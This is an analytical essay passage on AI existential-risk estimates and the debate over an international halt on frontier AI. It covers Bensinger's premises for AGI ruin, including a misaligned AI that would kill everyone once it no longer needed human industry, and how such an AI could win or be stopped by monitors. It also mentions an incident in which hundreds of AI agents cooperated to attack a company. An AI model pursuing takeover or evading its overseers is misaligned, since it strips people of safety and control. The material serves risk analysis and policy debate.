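An earlier project had put Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity to a harder test. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The two groups read background material and argued with each other for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

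At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

The sceptics also expected powerful AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 was 90 percent, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88. The two groups disagreed about what would happen next, including how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main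 force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic thought this would happen by 2450.

The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter suggested that this is because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, which takes more steps than pointing to the past. Another replied that this was probably the explanation but still counted against the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not good enough.

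Another commenter noticed that the concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised that position. Soares relies on this disjunctive argument, so the sceptics may have understood their opponents' individual claims better than how their opponents combined them.

Because the organizers chose people who strongly disagreed, the size of the gap is not evidence about expert opinion in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism community had referred the concerned participants. The fact that the two groups moved so little is more informative. Even the best question that would be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

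The sceptics' estimates now look dated. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred. The sceptics had also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would, and the Hugging Face incident was at least partly such a demonstration.

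### High estimates outside the group

People who reject much of the package can still have alarming estimates. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

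Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned and expects methods like interpretability to help, so he is far from MIRI's view of prosaic alignment. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models low but was worried about AI that might soon improve itself.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone could reach that estimate without accepting any of the five beliefs, just by being unable to rule them out, but nobody can get to 90 percent that way.

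Shlegeris gave a higher and more specific number in November. In a post quoted in Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), he gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year. His figure covers death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war, so it isn't an estimate of extinction. He was responding to an AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to match the staff of an AI company would arrive in 2027.

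Shlegeris's 20 percent estimate covers only one year. The same risk repeated every year for ten years would add up to about 89 percent, close to the pessimists' range, but a world that got through the first year might have learned how to reduce the risk. Still, his case shows that believing in very fast progress can lead someone to a high estimate even if, unlike Yudkowsky, they think experience with weaker AIs might make a large difference.

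Christiano has also come close to the pessimists' conditional claim. Axios reports that when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he would expect people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and that most people could die. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain and say everyone would die, but both sides now expect disaster if alignment does not improve. Christiano differs mostly in how much he thinks alignment can improve in time.

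These statements come from a few people who probably chose to work on AI risk because they already thought the danger was serious, so we can't infer from them how common such views are among AI researchers. They do show that people can reach a high estimate for reasons other than the pessimists' beliefs. The clearest case is Kokotajlo's estimate of 80 or 90 percent, which rests mainly on the race between companies.

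## Which of the beliefs carry the high estimates?

Soares and Kokotajlo both have very high estimates, but for different reasons, so a list of the pessimists' beliefs doesn't show which ones matter most. A belief carries an estimate if dropping it, while holding the others fixed, would lower the estimate substantially. Testing this requires an argument that specifies where each belief enters.

The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there was a canonical argument for AGI ruin, with premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that people expect ruin because of many separate lines of evidence rather than one neat deduction. He still wrote a deduction, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), and posted it without waiting for his colleagues to endorse it.

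### Bensinger's reconstruction

The argument is about "STEM-level" AGI, which can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as human scientists. The argument has four main premises.

1. Dangerous incentives are hard to remove. Without an alignment breakthrough, an AI like this that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. Good values are hard to instil. Without a breakthrough, the AI won't value human survival.
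3. Early systems will be capable enough. Unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale them up until they understand their situation and can kill everyone.
4. No rescue will come in time. Very probably, neither kind of breakthrough will happen before someone invents such an AI.

A linking premise is that if all this is true, early AGI will very probably kill everyone. "Early" means within five years of a developer first being able to build AGI within a year.

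The sharp left turn supports the premise about capability. The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment supports the premises about incentives and values, since Bensinger relies on Soares's argument that trained restraints fail once an AI reasons well. The beliefs that there is only one critical try and that prosaic methods fail both imply that values are harder to instil and a breakthrough is less likely. Distrust of institutions mainly supports the premise that no rescue will come.

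A commenter asked why people can't already perform a pivotal act, given that human scientists meet the definition of STEM-level intelligence. Bensinger replied that the weakest such AIs couldn't do it either, but that he expects far more powerful ones within a few years. The premise about capability therefore depends on AI moving through the human range fairly quickly.

Another commenter pointed out that not caring about people is different from wanting to kill them. An AI that depends on human industry would have to be confident it could replace that industry before killing people. It would therefore have a reason to wait, which might give people more time, but it would still be dangerous once it no longer needed them.

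### Would a misaligned AI win?

The same commenter complained that the premise about capability combines two very different abilities, understanding one's situation and being able to kill everyone. An AI could have the first without the second. titotal similarly objected that So8res's model takes an AI's victory for granted, and noted that an AI might do things we don't want without causing extinction.

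The most striking evidence in Bensinger's reply to titotal that AI would outclass us came from Go, where only a year separated the first time an AI beat a human professional from the last time a professional beat the best AI. Bensinger grants that this doesn't prove the same would happen in science that depends on physical data. A Go program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself, but commenters on his reconstruction argued that new technology takes many rounds of experiment, however clever the inventor is.

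A rough estimate by Bensinger and a colleague shows how much this matters. In an unpublished draft from 2017, they gave even odds that fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, with plenty of laboratory staff, could within 25 years develop nanotechnology good enough for a decisive advantage. Suppose that an AI does the same work but thinks 1,000 times faster, and that a share *e* of the 25 years goes on experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. The AI would need

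$$25 \times \left(e + \frac{1-e}{1000}\right)\ \text{years}.$$

This is about nine days if *e* is zero and about two and a half years if *e* is 10 percent. The longer period would give people far more time to notice and respond. Bensinger thinks the limiting factor is very probably thinking, but nobody has measured *e*.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could strengthen many of the obstacles Sable gets past in the book. Companies could guard their models' weights better, biology laboratories could tighten security, and cheap language models could read an AI's memory and messages for signs of plotting. There might also be billions of other capable AIs that would oppose a takeover by any one agent.

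Bensinger doubts that other AIs would help. He argues that if they don't value human survival, they have no reason to protect us and may prefer to help remove us. Dung compares AIs to people, who can't destroy humanity alone and find it hard to cooperate in large groups. An AI might also resist a rival's takeover because it would lose out too. The Hugging Face incident supports both sides. Hundreds of agents cooperated within a week, but most of the activity came from a single model, and the company they attacked contained them.

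### Dropping one belief at a time

Treating victory as a separate premise gives five conditions for ruin. Let *i* be the probability that dangerous incentives persist, *v* that good values are missing, *c* that early systems become highly capable, *w* that a misaligned AI would win, and *n* that no rescue comes, each assuming the earlier ones. Leaving aside cases where a breakthrough comes but isn't enough,

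$$P(\text{ruin}) \approx i \times v \times c \times w \times n.$$

If each belief has a probability of 98 percent, the product is about 90 percent. If one of them drops to *x*, the estimate falls to about 0.92*x*. The new values of *x* below are judgements inferred from the arguments on each side, not published forecasts, and the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

Without a sharp left turn, developers would probably still build dangerously capable AI, only more slowly. Cappelen and colleagues add that even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons systems could threaten humanity. If *c* falls only to 90 percent, the estimate falls to 83 percent.

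But the other beliefs are hard to hold fixed. Bensinger writes that MIRI's arguments for sudden, rapid gains are possibly the main reason it is more pessimistic than others about governments. Slower progress would also leave AIs more evenly matched. If *n* also falls to 70 percent and *w* to 80, the estimate is about 48 percent. This helps explain the takeoff dispute between Yudkowsky and Collier. Yudkowsky can say that his case doesn't need a fast takeoff if his other beliefs stay the same, but Collier can object that a slow takeoff would undermine those beliefs.

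The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment overlaps with the claim that prosaic methods fail. Suppose an AI ends up with good values only if training produces them in the laboratory, which has a 20 percent chance, and they survive outside it, which has a 10 percent chance. Then *v* is 98 percent. If good values were certain to survive, *v* would be 80 percent and the estimate 74. If training were certain to produce them, *v* would be 90 percent and the estimate 83. Dropping either belief alone has a modest effect because the other keeps *v* high, but dropping both removes the premise that the AI will lack good values.

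Suppose instead that prosaic methods work half the time from start to finish. That halves *v*, and the estimate falls to about 46 percent. Bensinger would object that careless developers might not use them. One of his examples of a modest claim about society is that if fifty large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of being careful, the chance of at least one careless company would be

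$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

On this view, a reliable alignment method wouldn't be enough unless something also restrained the companies that ignored it. But the calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, and a law binding all of them would change it. The calculation also matters less if aligned AIs would defeat a single rogue one, so its importance again depends on who would win.

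Useful practice on weaker systems would make a breakthrough more likely, though the critical try would still be irreversible. If practice raised the chance of rescue to 30 percent, the estimate would be about 65 percent. Kraus would probably expect practice to help more than that. He finds it unclear why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first that could defeat us. Without such a break, developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer.

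Short timelines aren't one of the five beliefs, but Bensinger calls them a major reason for his pessimism. In his list of reasons for MIRI, he says he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. If it were 50 years away, he says, it would still be the largest single risk we face, because the necessary alignment work could easily take longer than that. Soares seems to think a shorter delay would help, since he told Carlsmith he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

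### How much do claims about society matter?

Soares thinks a rapid rise in humanity's competence is what could overturn his whole case. Bensinger seems to disagree in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*. He thinks a high doom estimate requires strong claims about the alignment and deployment problems but only weak claims about society. The deployment problem, as he uses the term, is how to use powerful AI, or some other means, to stop anyone from destroying the world with such AI.

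He was responding to two critics. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had said that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, and that this made it look overconfident because sociology isn't predictable. The researcher Stefan Schubert had found that nine of Bensinger's ten basic reasons for expecting ruin were about AI and one was about society.

Bensinger's main claim about society is that humanity isn't a single well-coordinated agent that always matches its efforts to the size of a problem. That claim is very easy to believe. He thinks some disagreements about society matter only at the margin. For example, people who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might disagree about whether a careful project has eight months or twelve to perform a pivotal act.

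Soares and Bensinger can both be right, because a modest claim can still be essential to an argument. Few people would dispute that humanity is badly coordinated, but the case for ruin would fail if humanity turned out to be very well coordinated. The removal test measures how much the conclusion depends on a belief, while Bensinger is describing how bold the belief is.

Schubert refined his objection, arguing that ruin from AI is uncertain because it depends on how society responds, which is itself uncertain. Bensinger agreed that there was tension, and said that uncertainty about society was one of his largest reasons for hope, though uncertainty about how hard alignment is might be an even larger one. But he said that uncertainty doesn't make the odds even, quoting Yudkowsky's remark that nobody gets a 50-50 chance of winning the lottery just because they either win or they don't.

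The reply works only if the response humanity needs is nearly as unlikely as a winning lottery ticket. Bensinger thinks that response is very unlikely, because civilization would have to do something much harder than anything it has done before. He allows that people might panic and ban some kinds of AI, and that this might buy five years, or even twenty, but he would still expect catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035. In a comment on *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, he says we are almost certainly doomed unless humanity "gets its act together in a massive way".

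Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, tried to estimate how much a better response would reduce the risk of AI takeover. His estimates range from 75 percent with almost no safety effort to 7 percent with a strong international agreement. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* describes the scenario closest to today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk in that scenario at about 45 percent.

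Going from 45 to 7 percent divides the odds of takeover by about 11. The same reduction in odds would take someone who starts at 90 percent to about 45 percent, and someone who starts at 99 percent to about 90. Greenblatt's figures are his own judgements, and they are for takeover, which need not mean extinction. The drop also depends on a response far beyond anything governments have yet attempted, so it doesn't contradict Bensinger's view that ordinary improvements would achieve little.

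### What the test shows

The table starts from an estimate of 90 percent and gives the result of dropping each belief alone. The last two rows are additions to the five beliefs.

| Belief dropped | Premise it supports | Estimate afterwards | Who would dispute that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left turn | Early systems are capable enough | 83%, or about 48% if other beliefs weaken too | Collier, who thinks the case depends on it |
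| Capabilities generalize further than alignment | Incentives are hard to remove; values are hard to instil | 74% | Soares, who treats it as central |
| Weaker systems teach too little before the one critical try | Values are hard to instil; no rescue comes | 65% | Christiano, who expects practice to help more |
| Prosaic methods fail | Values are hard to instil; no rescue comes | 46% if they work half the time | Bensinger, because some developers would be careless |
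| Institutions can't cope | No rescue comes | About 45% with a strong international agreement | Soares, who thinks his whole case could collapse |
| Timelines are short | No rescue comes | Little change for a delay of 20 years; below 50% for 200 | Soares, who expects a delay past 2070 to help a lot |
| A misaligned AI would win | Early systems are capable enough | 46% if it wins half the time | Bensinger, who thinks AI would far outclass human reasoning |

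Some of the largest effects come from assuming that a premise has a 50% chance of being false, so the ranking depends partly on how plausible that assumption is. Halving the chance that prosaic methods fail requires a major disagreement with MIRI about alignment, but halving the chance that an AI would win requires less, because someone can accept everything MIRI says about goals and still expect experiments, security or rival AIs to hinder the AI.

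Kraus identifies much the same weak points. Kraus considers it unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The first question covers the premises about incentives and values, and the second is the premise that Soares left out. The third covers the left turn, practice on weaker systems and the response of institutions, which the table lists separately.

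There is now some evidence on the third question. Kraus found it implausible that Sable could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, while its makers did no real safety testing and the world had no meaningful AI regulation. AI has since proved several famous conjectures. In the same period, OpenAI let outside investigators study its agents, and the US government delayed the release of a leading model. The real world is more alert than the one in the book, but in November 2026 Amodei was still only proposing a law.

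Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is premature. The three questions also show what 90 percent requires. Someone has to give the pessimistic answer to each about a 97 percent chance, because

$$0.97^{3} \approx 91\%,$$

whereas giving each an 80 percent chance produces an estimate of only 51 percent.

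## Why do people who expect ruin campaign for an international halt?

Someone who thinks ruin is more than 90 percent likely might be tempted to give up, and in April 2022 Yudkowsky seemed close to doing so. Kraus recalls that on April 1 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as an April Fool's Day joke. A commenter later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and one of the answers in the post were jokes. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that persuading people to listen would not save it either. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later.

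He suggested that people aim for "dignity" instead of survival, and defined it as humanity's log odds of surviving. If *p* is the chance of survival, dignity in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Anything that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit, so raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds about as much as raising it from 33 to 50 percent. Work that barely changes the percentage therefore still counts, and separate contributions add up. Ten bits would turn a 0.1 percent chance into about 50 percent, though Yudkowsky warned his readers not to expect that.

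### From dignity to "shut it down"

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky refused to sign, arguing in TIME that it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on computing power that would come down as algorithms improved. He had assumed a halt had no popular support, as he later told an interviewer, but he heard from friends that people outside the AI industry often responded to the danger by saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". Still, in a note added two days after the essay appeared, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the policy: "I expect that we all die."

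MIRI changed its priorities in the same year. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained why in January 2024. Recent language models had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public was also taking the danger more seriously than the leaders had expected. Yudkowsky's essay was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their doom estimates. Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. One colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and should do technical work that regulators could use.

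In May 2024 MIRI announced that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI 2024). It would not soften this message to win allies, because its leaders feared that ordinary political bargaining would produce a law too weak to work. They thought politicians would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that the alternative would kill their own children. MIRI also made a smaller request, that governments and companies build an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements they would need if they later decided to stop.

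The book followed in September 2025. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI which laws would help, and in November its governance team published the longer draft agreement. Outside MIRI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The campaign grew beyond MIRI in 2026, when Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

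### What the draft agreement would do

Member countries would promise not to build superintelligence or do anything that materially advances towards it, since nobody knows how close developers can safely go. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body would carry out inspections and update the limits.

Developers would find it hard to get approval for a training run between the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and its outright limit of 10²⁴. They would have to submit their code and data and use only techniques from an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Existing models have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP of further training. Companies have published the weights of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues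 think governments can stop people from improving them much.

Limits on chips make the limits on training enforceable. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so the largest cluster outside the system would need

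$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

to reach the prohibited amount, or about two years of running at full speed. Tracking new chips is easier than it sounds, because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

A determined cheat could do better by hiding about 390 H100s, which by the same arithmetic could complete a prohibited run in a month. The cluster would use about as much power as a few hundred average American homes. Satellites can find sites with more than 10,000 chips from their heat and power lines, but they would probably miss this one. Scher and colleagues would look for it through sales records, interviews, and whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

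They also chose a limit low enough to leave a margin for cheating. They did not expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 algorithms to be dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would need about 39,000 chips to finish in a month, and satellites could find that many. The margin would disappear if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

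Under the draft, people could go on using existing AI, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing, even above the training limit. These permissions may be the most outdated part of the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. By September 2026 Amodei was alarmed at how fast AI was helping to build its successors, so a halt agreed now might have to be much stricter than the draft.

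The agreement has no end date. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include an alignment field that has been solving its problems for years, agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment.

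### Why ask institutions they distrust?

The pessimists expect companies and governments to mishandle alignment, yet they want governments to negotiate and police one of the most demanding treaties in history. They argue that stopping takes less competence than building superintelligence safely, which would require officials and managers to pick out the real solution while experts disagreed, and to be right the first time. Officials enforcing a halt would have to count chips, inspect buildings and refuse permission, and they could correct many of their mistakes. If they overlooked a small cluster or set a limit slightly too high, they would probably have time to fix it before anyone built something lethal.

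Governments have some experience with this kind of work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the draft to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and most of the draft's provisions have precedents in arms control. Not every government would have to be competent, either. In a later note on his TIME essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a halt would be impossible if every country had to volunteer, but that a coalition of nuclear powers might be able to impose one.

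This answer is convincing about keeping a halt going, but less so about starting and ending one. Soares's test case, the campaign to restrict pandemic research, also asked for a stop, and he judged that it had achieved almost nothing. MIRI now hopes that a crisis or near miss might produce the political will, although Soares argued in 2022 that warning shots would change little. Bourgon's 2024 answer, that a plan can be very unlikely to work and still be the best one available, is more modest and easier to defend.

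To end a halt, someone would have to decide that alignment was solved, which requires the competence that the pessimists say institutions lack. Bourgon acknowledged that regulators might struggle to recognize when that point had been reached. Soares has suggested avoiding the problem by working on brain emulation or human enhancement, where success would be easier to see. But the resulting smarter people would still have to judge whether their alignment solution was right, though they would presumably be better at it.

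### Cheating, force and cost

The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all obtained weapons anyway. Scher and colleagues say that a halt agreement must not let even one superintelligence be built.

They reply that a nuclear weapon serves the country that owns it, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders too. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat. But a government that put the danger at 10 percent might consider cheating a good gamble, so the treaty would be most stable if its members roughly shared the pessimists' estimate.

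Enforcement between the two main powers also has a weak point. If one country suspected a secret site in the other, it could request an inspection with 24 hours' notice, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus. While the Council had only two members, either could block inspections of its own sites, and each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic remedy, letting each country permanently switch off the other's chips, but leave it out of the draft.

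The last resort against countries that stay outside the halt or violate it is force. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than a nuclear war that his own policy might cause. Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons, and meant that a threat of nuclear retaliation should not stop a country from launching a conventional strike. He also argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that hiding this would be dishonest.

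The draft agreement limits force more carefully. Countries would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, state publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop when the threat ended. They could not use an attack to take territory or change a government. Abecassis, who co-wrote it, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. These rules make abuse less likely but don't resolve Vice's objection, because a nuclear power whose data centre had been bombed might not care that the attackers had followed them.

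Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks to a halt. The world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Secrets might leak through inspections, and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse for freedom, because if someone built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might end up controlling it.

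### How high does the risk have to be?

The drawbacks of a halt are easier to accept if extinction is nearly certain. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance would be enough to justify one, since governments impose strict rules on far smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power. Soares (2026) says in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that this weaker claim, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers.

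The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote a short, critical review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Rob Bensinger published a long response. Bensinger argued that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident in everything an optimist has to assume, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for 10 percent. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and estimates it at between 1 and 10 percent.

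At that level he favours "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many measures that each help somewhat, including ways to slow AI down when it starts improving itself. He said someone could logically put the risk at 10 percent and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew nobody who held both views.

The two positions are easier to compare with a formula. Let *r* be the risk of ruin if developers build superintelligence soon but take the cheaper precautions, and *d* the risk if they build it after a long halt. Let *h* be the chance that a halt, once governments agree to it, lasts long enough to help. Let *c* be the cost of the halt, expressed as the additional risk of ruin that would be equally bad. If a failed halt leaves the risk at *r*, a halt is worth its cost when

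$$h\,(r - d) > c.$$

The table gives the smallest *h* that would justify a halt. The figures for the pessimist and for the person with a 10 percent estimate are invented. The person with the 10 percent estimate shares MacAskill's view that measures short of a halt do a lot of good, and assumes that they halve the risk. The middle row uses Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk under today's level of precaution and under a strong international agreement.

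| Outlook | Risk if built soon | Risk after a halt | Smallest *h* if the halt costs 1 point | Smallest *h* if it costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 85% | 45% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Greenblatt's estimates | 45% | 7% | 2.6% | 13% |
| 10 percent estimate | 5% | 1% | 25% | No value is enough |

The first two rows are almost identical, so someone can support a halt without being nearly certain of doom. With a 10 percent estimate, the case for a halt depends on what it would sacrifice and on what else would work. If milder measures achieved nothing, a halt that sacrificed 5 points would be worthwhile with at least a 56 percent chance of lasting. A reader who commented on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, put the limits in roughly the right places. The reader wrote that at about 1 percent most people would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged, and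 at 50 percent or more everyone would want to ban thinking machines.

MacAskill would also dispute the other inputs. He worries that concentrating AI development in a few hands could help a small group seize power, a risk that would raise *c*. He also isn't sure that delay helps. He leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress is good at present, because the need to build more chips currently limits developers, and progress made now would leave less room for a sudden leap later. The draft partly meets this worry by restricting research on better chips and algorithms, so developers would not have a stockpile of improvements ready when the halt ended.

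Others questioned MacAskill's optimism about cheap measures. One commenter doubted that they would bring the risk below 50 percent, and thought it was up to him to show that they would be enough. That is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes to go ahead, but it doesn't justify a high estimate of the risk.

Bensinger later admitted that he had been overconfident about what MacAskill thought. In a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, he said MIRI cared far more about whether people agreed that a halt might be needed and that governments should step in than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 percent or higher. Shlegeris replied that the book had nevertheless made near-certain doom its central claim, and that critics could reasonably respond to that claim.

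### Slowing down, banning and pausing alone

Many people who reject a halt support measures that resemble its early stages. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between officials, warn each other of major training runs, and test ways of verifying limits. Amodei's plan for common standards and evaluators inside companies would fit into that sequence. The AI company employees who signed a statement in July 2026 also asked for something close to MIRI's off-switch, the means to slow down later. But Amodei wants to keep moving towards superintelligence at a safer pace, while MIRI wants development to stop until the exit conditions are met.

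In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes further than Amodei. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* said in a November 2026 headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. MIRI tries to avoid this in its draft by letting people keep using existing models. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

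A law like this would bind only one country. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months, an American pause longer than that would put the Chinese company ahead. Lifland gave a similar reason in November for thinking an international agreement is probably necessary. A pause by one country could still help if it persuaded others to join. Yudkowsky allowed for that in TIME, provided China could see that the United States was trying to prevent a disaster rather than gain an advantage.
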